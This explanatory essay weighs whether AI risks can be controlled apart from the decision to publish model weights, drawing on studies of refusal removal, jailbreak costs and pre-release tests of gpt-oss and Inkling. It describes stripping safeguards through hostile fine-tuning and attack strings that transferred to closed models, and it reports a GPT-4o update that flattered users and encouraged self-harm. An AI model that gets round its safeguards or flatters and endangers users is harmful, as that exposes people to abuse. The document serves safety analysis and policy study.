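# Whether the risks of an AI model can be controlled separately from the decision to release its weights

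## What open and closed release change about control

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download them and run the model. Under closed release, the developer keeps the weights private, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer runs, such as a chatbot. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published weights, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

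People who work on AI policy disagree about whether risk control is separable from the decision to release a model's weights. Some hold that publishing the weights largely determines how dangerous a model will be, because the developer permanently loses most of its means of control. Others hold that testing, accountability and law matter more than openness, and that the same rules should apply to open and closed models. Risk control here means any measure by a developer, host, user or government that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. It is separable if the same measures are available, and work about as well, whichever way the developer releases the model.

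### Weights and the ways to release them

A language model uses numbers called weights to compute an output from an input, such as a question. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. The same file of weights holds both a model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain requests, so anyone who has the file can change either.

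OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has about 117 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but it can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in a 2024 report on open models that such changes typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can help a model handle a minority language or draft legal documents, but it can also remove the model's refusals.

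*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists levels of access to a model, from least to most open. A fully closed model stays inside the company. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, with time between them to look for problems. Hosted access lets the public use the model through an app or website, while an API lets other companies' software send requests to the model, so that those companies can build products on it. Next come models that people can download, and finally fully open ones, which the developer publishes along with the training data and code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds an API through which customers can fine-tune a model without holding its weights.

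A developer's control over a model depends on whether others can download its weights. As long as the model runs only on the developer's service, the developer can monitor it and switch it off, and the model counts as closed however many people use it. Once anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. Some developers choose an option between the two and send weights only to approved researchers, but Solaiman warns that recipients can pass the files on.

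"Open source" requires more than "open-weight", though companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, a developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose rating each component separately instead of placing models on a single scale from closed to open, since a model can have open weights and secret training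 data.

The missing components matter a good deal to outsiders who want to check how a model came to behave as it does, but much less to someone misusing the model, who needs only the weights. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to the weights as the main governance concern.

### Which controls survive publication

Training-stage controls shape what a model knows or can do and are passed on with the weights, whereas service-side controls work only while the developer runs the model. This difference appears at nearly every stage of a model's development and use.

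Control starts with the training data, from which a developer can leave out text on subjects such as dangerous pathogens. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The control survives publication because the downloaded model never learned the material. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, filtering can resist hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the research so far that filtering has lasting effects when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets a simple tendency such as toxic language. A determined person with the right data can also teach the model the missing subject.

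Any developer can test a model before release, but an open-weight model needs to be tested for more. A closed developer mainly needs to know how the model behaves inside its own service, while an open-weight developer also needs to know what the model could do after someone else retrains it. Testing only the released version therefore understates the risk. A closed developer can also still act on a danger it discovers a week after launch, whereas a danger discovered after the weights are published is too late to change the decision to release them.

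Staged release extends the testing period, provided that the weights stay private until the last stage. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in effect when the weights are released, but further training can undo it. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers there and at the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight language models they tested. Developers have looked for training methods that resist tampering, but Casper and colleagues report that, under attack by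 outside testers, the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is not much work. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

People also remove safety training from open models outside laboratories. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, along with 8,164 compressed copies. These figures count uploads rather than distinct models, and they are weak evidence of how many people use the models for harm. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

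Filters are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. An honest company that builds a product on an open-weight model still needs filters against accidents and casual abuse, and OpenAI tells companies using gpt-oss that they may have to add their own to match the protection in its hosted services.

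Releasing the weights removes monitoring and account bans more completely. A closed developer can record requests, look for misuse and ban the people responsible. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the developer can't see the requests and has no account to close. Many people run large open-weight models on rented computers, though, and the companies that rent them out could in principle set and enforce conditions of use. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. Such conditions would help less with smaller models. gpt-oss-120b, which came close to some of OpenAI's closed models on several tests when it was released, needs only one chip.

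Closed developers also have more control over repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, once they learn of it. When a closed developer applies the fix to its service, every user gets it. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch to it, and anyone misusing the model has good reason to keep the old one.

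Open and closed release differ most clearly in whether a model can be withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. In 2026 the US government shut down access to Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak involving cyberattacks. Neither a rollback nor a shutdown is possible for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. When OpenAI published the weights, it acknowledged that if attackers retrained the model for harm, the company could neither add protections nor revoke access.

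Hosting platforms keep some of the power that the developer gives up. Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues judge this a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Deletion does not remove copies on private disks or other sites. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. 10a Labs found that copies remain after the original is deleted, but also that three accounts had made 52 percent of the compressed copies on Hugging Face, so a platform that acted early against a few accounts could slow the spread.

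Laws that govern users still apply after a model's weights are published. Fraud is a crime whichever model the fraudster used. Governments can also punish people who make or spread unauthorised synthetic content, or require companies that manufacture DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and neither measure depends on who holds the weights. Enforcement is harder when the offender used a downloaded model, because its developer has no records of that use, whereas the developer of a closed model may have records that identify the offender. Researchers have proposed marking weights so that investigators can trace a model. The UK AI Security Institute compares such marks to fingerprints, which are useful although a careful person can avoid leaving them.

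Licences are weaker than criminal law. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. It is also not settled who should answer for harm after a model has passed between several parties. Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and researchers, lists both the original developer and firms that adapt models among the responsible parties. Bengio and colleagues regard accountability for modified models as an open question.

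### A decision that goes one way

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, but nobody can make the model closed again afterward. A developer that waits therefore keeps both options. Özcan and colleagues conclude that openness should come in tiers, with capable models published only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be managed.

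Open release cannot be undone and closed access can, but this difference alone does not settle whether to release a model's weights. How much it matters depends on the model, since an irreversible release does little damage if the model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. Delaying release also delays its benefits. Outside researchers can examine a published model far more thoroughly than one behind an API, and hospitals or banks can run it without sending confidential data to another company. Some users also value the permanence, because the developer cannot later withdraw or change a model they rely on.

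A closed release stays closed only while the developer's security holds. A thief who copied the weights would escape every service-side control, and might get a more capable model than any available for download. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Three claims about treating open and closed models alike

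People who say that open and closed models should be treated the same may mean different things. The mildest claim is that a government can require both kinds of developer to test a model, publish the results, report serious incidents and pay for harm caused by negligence. A stronger claim is that developers can reach the same level of safety whichever way they release a model. Another is that differences in governance (how carefully developers, hosts and governments manage a model) explain more of the harm than differences in openness.

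The law can place the same duties on open and closed developers without giving the public the same protection. Suppose a legislature orders every developer to cut off access within a day of learning that a model helps people to build weapons. A closed developer can comply. An open-weight developer can take down its download page, but existing copies will go on working. The problem is smaller for a duty to test, which both can carry out in full, so much depends on whether the law requires an action or a result. In 2024, NTIA argued that governments and developers should manage the risks of both kinds of model but might need different measures for each.

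The claim about governance goes back to at least March 2024, when Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from that May, accepts part of the argument but places some safety measures in the model and others in the system around it. A group of academics, companies and campaigners has since developed the argument that a model's risk depends on the safeguards, moderation and governance around it as well as on its weights, a view summarised in Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI*.

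Good evidence suggests that closed models vary greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for each of four leading closed models, and the estimates ranged from under $100 to more than $14,000. Casper and colleagues put the cost of retraining an open-weight model for harm at perhaps tens of dollars, even for a model with fairly strong resistance. On price alone, the weakest closed model was hardly better protected than an open one. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different kinds of attack, and because the developer of a closed model can fix a jailbreak, while a retrained copy of an open model works indefinitely. It shows that withholding the weights does not make a model safe, but not that governance matters more than openness, since the best-defended models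 in the test were also closed.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people make 100 attempts to misuse a closed model. Refusals stop 80, monitoring stops 18 of the other 20, and 2 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, and all 100 attempts come from determined misusers who train away the refusals and run the model where nobody monitors it, all 100 succeed.

Next, suppose that a training-stage control, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, halves the number of successes in both cases. The closed model then allows 1 success and the open model 50. The control prevents more successes on the open model, 50 rather than 1, but the open model still allows fifty times as many as the closed one. To bring the open model down to the 2 successes that the closed model allowed at the start, the training-stage control would have to stop 98 of every 100 attempts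 on its own.

These results depend heavily on who the misusers are. If only 10 of the 100 attempts come from determined people and the other 90 come from people who use the published model as they find it, refusals still stop 80 percent of the 90. The remaining 18 succeed, as do the 10 determined attempts, making 28 successes before any training-stage control. The closed figure also varies, depending on how well the developer applies its controls. If a developer keeps its weights private but does no monitoring and trains refusals so badly that they stop only 30 attempts, 70 succeed.

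## The July 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 American AI companies argued publicly about whether open-weight models make people safer or less safe. The dispute followed the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot ranked it above every competitor except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Chinese news report *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (观察者网, 2026). Even at half a byte per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, so K3 needs many chips, while gpt-oss-120b needs one. K3 was still much cheaper to use than the best American models.

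Four days after the launch, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some US officials again wanted to restrict Chinese open models, after colleagues who feared holding back innovation had stopped similar plans in 2025. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Other officials said they supported open weights but objected to how Moonshot had built K3, accusing the company of copying Claude Fable through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). A Moonshot executive replied that K3's gains came from its own design, according to 吕's *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

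On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the main figures. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. In 41 tasks on flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 tasks on average. K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company network, but nobody was defending it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping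 with any of this.

### The letter's safety argument

Twenty-five companies and organisations published a three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. The list had more than 270 names when Microsoft closed it, but Anthropic's was not among them.

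The signatories devote most of the letter to the economic benefits of open weights, which they say make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They begin the part on safety by accepting that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer cannot control the weights after release, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. However, they deny that prohibition is the right response.

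The signatories argue that closed models can be breached or misused, and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If an economy relies on a few such models, one theft, flaw or shutdown affects everyone who depends on that model. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to simulate and detect attacks. They also argue that open models let many researchers examine their behaviour, find flaws and develop safeguards. They conclude that openness may be among the best ways to make AI safe and secure.

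FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks bear out the point about closed models, but they do not show that open models are safer.

The US government's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 supports the argument about single points of failure. The shutdown also took Anthropic's Mythos model offline and lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Customers lost access to the models, whereas a company running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access. But the same kind of shutdown would also cut off an attacker, and that control doesn't exist for an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines.

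Defenders need capable models, but a closed developer can supply those through its service. With open weights, a security team can work without sending details of its weaknesses to another company, and no supplier can refuse its requests or end its access. But the joint assessment found the leading American models far better than K3 at cyberattack tasks, so a defender who wanted the strongest tool in July 2026 needed a closed one.

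### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities, and named two larger worries.

One worry is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than the United States and uses them for military dominance or repression. Amodei considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. The other worry is that people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Amodei thinks open weights may well add to this second risk, because safeguards are hard to apply, use is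 hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. But stopping American businesses from using the models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

Amodei proposes tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Amodei thinks they should establish whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, perhaps with new methods such as modular training. China would have to take part for the tests to work. Amodei thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

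Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories were more cautious than this wording suggests, since they used "may" in their main conclusion. Amodei gives an example from biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid-19 vaccines into use. Defence is slower here than in software, where a company can send its users a fix within days, because a government facing a new virus has to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

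In the proposal for equal tests, Amodei does not say whether the law should require a test of what a model can do or of how likely it is to cause harm after release. A test of capability alone would hold open and closed developers to the same standard. If the test measured the likelihood of harm, a closed developer could count its monitoring and account bans toward a pass, but an open-weight developer could not, so the test would block more open releases than closed ones.

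### What the two sides disagree about

The signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban and accept that a developer loses control of weights it has published. They also think open weights widen access and give customers more control. Both want targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation, though the letter does not define which distillation is unlawful.

Two of their disagreements are empirical questions that researchers could answer: whether outsiders with access to weights produce safeguards that work, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given model. The answer to the second may well differ between fields. Wide access could favour defenders in software, where fixes spread fast, and attackers in biology, so each side could be right about its own example.

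They also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete, which is partly a matter of values. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Nobody can reverse an open release once harm appears, so the signatories' rule is least suited to open-weight models, which are the models they want to protect.

### Commercial interests

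Everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more companies run their own, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. 吕 describes Microsoft as hedging, because it is OpenAI's largest shareholder but can also earn money from hosting open models in its cloud business, and it avoids depending on one closed supplier. Meta has long given away its Llama models, which makes it harder for competitors to charge high prices. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that mostly cannot afford to train large models. Both firms signed the open letter, and so did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group whose founding they led. 虎嗅网's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, points out that the same interests appear on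 the list more than once.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations approaching $1 trillion that depended on customers continuing to pay for closed models. 吕 interpreted OpenAI's absence from the first list of signatories as a defence of that business. OpenAI signed within days, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, although signing a letter commits a company to little. Anthropic's interest is clearer, since cheap open models compete directly with its only major product. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had never been the goal. Mandatory tests could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford them, though the exemption for less capable models would spare most start-ups. These commercial interests don't determine whether Amodei is right about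 viruses or whether the signatories are right about single points of failure.

### The comparison with open-source software

The letter's claim that many people examining a model will make it safer comes from open-source software, whose code anyone can read and improve. Such software now runs most of the internet, and its supporters have long argued that letting the public look for flaws makes code more secure than keeping it secret.

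*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) explains why the comparison with open-source software may fail. It draws on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. That depends on what each side would have known anyway, what each can put to use, how many people will work on fixes, how well the fixes work and how easily they spread. In software, these factors favor defenders because attackers often find flaws without seeing the code, a patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

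AI models are harder to fix than ordinary software. Researchers often cannot tell which part of a model causes a bad behaviour, so their fixes tend to be partial, and nobody can make the owner of a downloaded copy install them. Users also have less reason to install a safety update, because it often removes something they could do before, whereas a software patch protects the person who installs it. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness in AI tends to favour attackers, and they expect the balance to vary from model to model.

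A programmer can read source code line by line, but a model's weights are a list of numbers that nobody can yet read that way. 虎嗅网 argues that the letter therefore replaces the argument for open-source software, that people can read it, with the claim that a model is safe because people can test it. People can test a closed model too, although the developer decides how.

Having the weights does help with some research. Seger and colleagues accept that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs nearly full access to the model. They also describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights had helped outside researchers find a weakness in closed models, as the letter's signatories would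 expect, but an attacker could have found it the same way and kept it secret.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The view that governance matters more than openness owes much to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main premise is that whether an output does harm usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about. A phishing email, for instance, may contain only a deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious part is the linked web page, which the user never showed the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary ones too. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading context afterward.

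Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks arrive, such as in the scanners that check incoming email. An email scanner works equally well whether the sender used an open or a closed model. If most useful defences are like this, risks can largely be controlled separately from the decision to release a model's weights. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for outputs that are harmful in any context, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

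The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects mainly to a blanket rule against safety measures inside the model. A more damaging objection follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that a closed developer can monitor requests and identify misuse afterward. They write that this is much easier than training a model to refuse, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account. This monitoring supplies the context that the model lacks, but it requires someone to run the model for the user. Their proposal that every host should monitor for misuse, whether its models are open or closed, would cover companies that rent out access to K3 but not someone who runs a smaller model at home.

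The argument's premise about missing context is also weaker now than in 2024 for some tasks. Its authors wanted testers to give early warning of models that could automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to stealing data, and K3's simulated attack is a step in that direction. A model that breaks into a network stage by stage has much more context than one that writes a single email. Refusals might therefore work better for such tasks in closed models, but users can still train refusals out of open ones.

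*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) makes a more moderate case for governance. Its 18 authors, from AI companies, universities and civil society, met in Italy at a meeting sponsored by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. They agreed that a model's design and the way a company runs it can matter at least as much as whether its weights are released. For example, a closed model that nobody monitors lacks the safety that closed release makes possible. They also agreed that publishing weights tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do, and that the harm can be irreversible. These points support careful governance of every model, but not the stronger claim that developers can make a model equally safe with open or closed release.

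In 2024 the group knew of no compelling evidence that a major AI company had published a model it clearly should not have. The group called this judgement tentative, partly because nobody had a good way to measure the overall effects of a release. It also thought the conflict between supporters and opponents of open models was fading, which the accusations of July 2026 contradict. Yet the letter and Amodei's reply are both consistent with the group's main conclusion that open and closed models will exist side by side. The group also found a lack of public information about how well closed developers' monitoring works, and neither document provides any.

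### Whether release is decisive

Seger and colleagues make the fullest early case that the release decision largely determines the risk. They assume that some future models will be able to cause extreme harm, such as mass casualties or the disruption of vital services. They add that users can retrain a published model to cause harm and that its developer cannot recall it. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, could turn off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. A finished model is also cheap to run. They estimate that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train but could run on rented chips for $4 an hour.

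Their last premise is that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, for instance by giving vetted researchers special access. Seger and colleagues conclude only that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and in 2023 they judged that existing models had arguably not reached that point. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, also signed the Carnegie paper.

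The best reply uses marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines as the extra risk of misuse that open models create beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped develop this framework, report that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images without consent. If they are right, the decision to release a model's weights affects some risks much more than others.

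The method gives a fairly reassuring result for K3 on cyberattacks, because K3 scored only eight percentage points above GLM-5.2. But once K3's weights are public, K3 becomes the baseline for the next model, which may again add only a little. Each model in a long series of releases could pass this test, even if the series as a whole greatly increased the capabilities anyone can download.

The premise that users can remove safeguards has held up well since 2023, as the University of Waterloo's tests of 21 open models show. The assumption about who decides whether to release a model has held up less well. Seger and colleagues expected the most capable models to come almost entirely from well-funded laboratories in leading countries, and directed much of their advice at those developers. K3 did come from such a laboratory, but one outside American jurisdiction, and the White House's framework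 left out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Anthropic can still decide whether to publish Claude's weights, but if competitors publish models of similar ability a few months later, its decision affects when that ability becomes public more than whether it does. For this reason, Amodei wants tests that China would also accept.

### Concentration of power

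Some supporters of open weights care less about accidents and misuse than about who controls AI. The letter's signatories warn against leaving critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, gave a similar reason for publishing Stable Diffusion, objecting to "a centralized, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. On this view, a closed developer's control over its model is itself a danger, because the company can use that control against its customers or the public as well as against criminals.

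Seger and colleagues agree that power over AI should be spread more widely but doubt that publishing weights achieves much of this. Publishing weights helps people adapt models and build products with them, and it puts downward pressure on the prices of closed models, but it gives the public almost no say in what the leading developers build next or how governments regulate them. They suggest regulation and public deliberation as ways to give the public that say. But these methods are slower than publishing a model, which gives its users some independence at once, and a government can also misuse power over AI.

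David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West went further in *Nature* in 2024, arguing that openness does little to reduce concentration while a few large companies control the computing power and data needed to build the largest models. Seger and colleagues add that a company that publishes a model can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its tools. K3 partly counters this argument, since a new competitor put pressure on the leading American companies. But few people could train a model of that size or even run it on their own equipment. Most users would have to rent machines from a cloud company, and those machines would probably contain Nvidia's chips. Open weights can therefore weaken the companies that sell access to models while strengthening the ones that supply the hardware, several of which signed the letter.

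Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian states. Publishing weights offers little protection against that, because a government can use open models and still keep its own best models secret. Amodei proposes limiting such governments' access to advanced chips, which would slow their training of new models whether or not anyone later published the weights.

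## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing models with their refusals removed

OpenAI and the American company Thinking Machines have each tried to find out, before publishing a model's weights, what the model could do if other people modified it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, and Thinking Machines tested a larger model called Inkling in 2026. In these worst-case fine-tuning tests, each company trained copies of its model to stop refusing harmful requests, measured what the copies could do, and used the results in deciding whether to publish.

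### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that these refusals are little guide to the worst case, because a determined attacker will retrain the model. They worked inside OpenAI before the release, and tried to make a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could.

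The testers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Stating these assumptions makes the results easier to interpret, since a model that is useless to a novice may still help a professional team. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that many developers routinely leave the attacker's skills and resources vague or unstated.

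The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. This did not lower its scores on general science questions. They also trained copies of the model to be better at the dangerous subjects, giving them a web browser for biology tasks and a computer terminal for hacking exercises.

OpenAI judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so if the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. In biology, the researchers also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

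OpenAI ran four biology tests itself. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in written laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench is similar but uses 52 procedures that experts had used in their own laboratories and that aren't available online, so a model can't have memorised the answers. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

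For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. They trained on 264 challenges and held back a set of professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five simulated networks, where the model had to carry out several steps of an attack in sequence.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
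|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
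| Simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | No comparison |

Removing the refusals made the largest difference on Gryphon Free Response. The release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the 20 percent that OpenAI used as an approximate expert score. Testing only the release version would have missed this. The model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI's attempt to limit the biology in the training data made no obvious difference. Once OpenAI had removed its refusals too, the closed model o4-mini scored about the same, despite having about twice as much biology data.

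Retraining barely improved the hacking scores. gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

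Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the competitors. But the study may understate the danger in other ways. Its training data was limited and its tools were fairly simple, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, and most of the tests use harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can also retrain it with methods and software invented later, so within a few years an attacker may be able to get much more dangerous capabilities from the same weights than OpenAI could in August 2025.

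### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling in mid-July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that the model has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would be too large for six chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people couldn't run it on their own equipment, but they could run it on a rented machine.

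Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the safety assessment of Inkling. In internal tests, the company examined what the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Other tests covered ordinary harmful requests and tasks in which the model used software tools. The company also presented harmful requests alongside similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

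Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable people, including those about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Those that looked at safeguards instead did not find them meaningfully weaker than the safeguards of such models.

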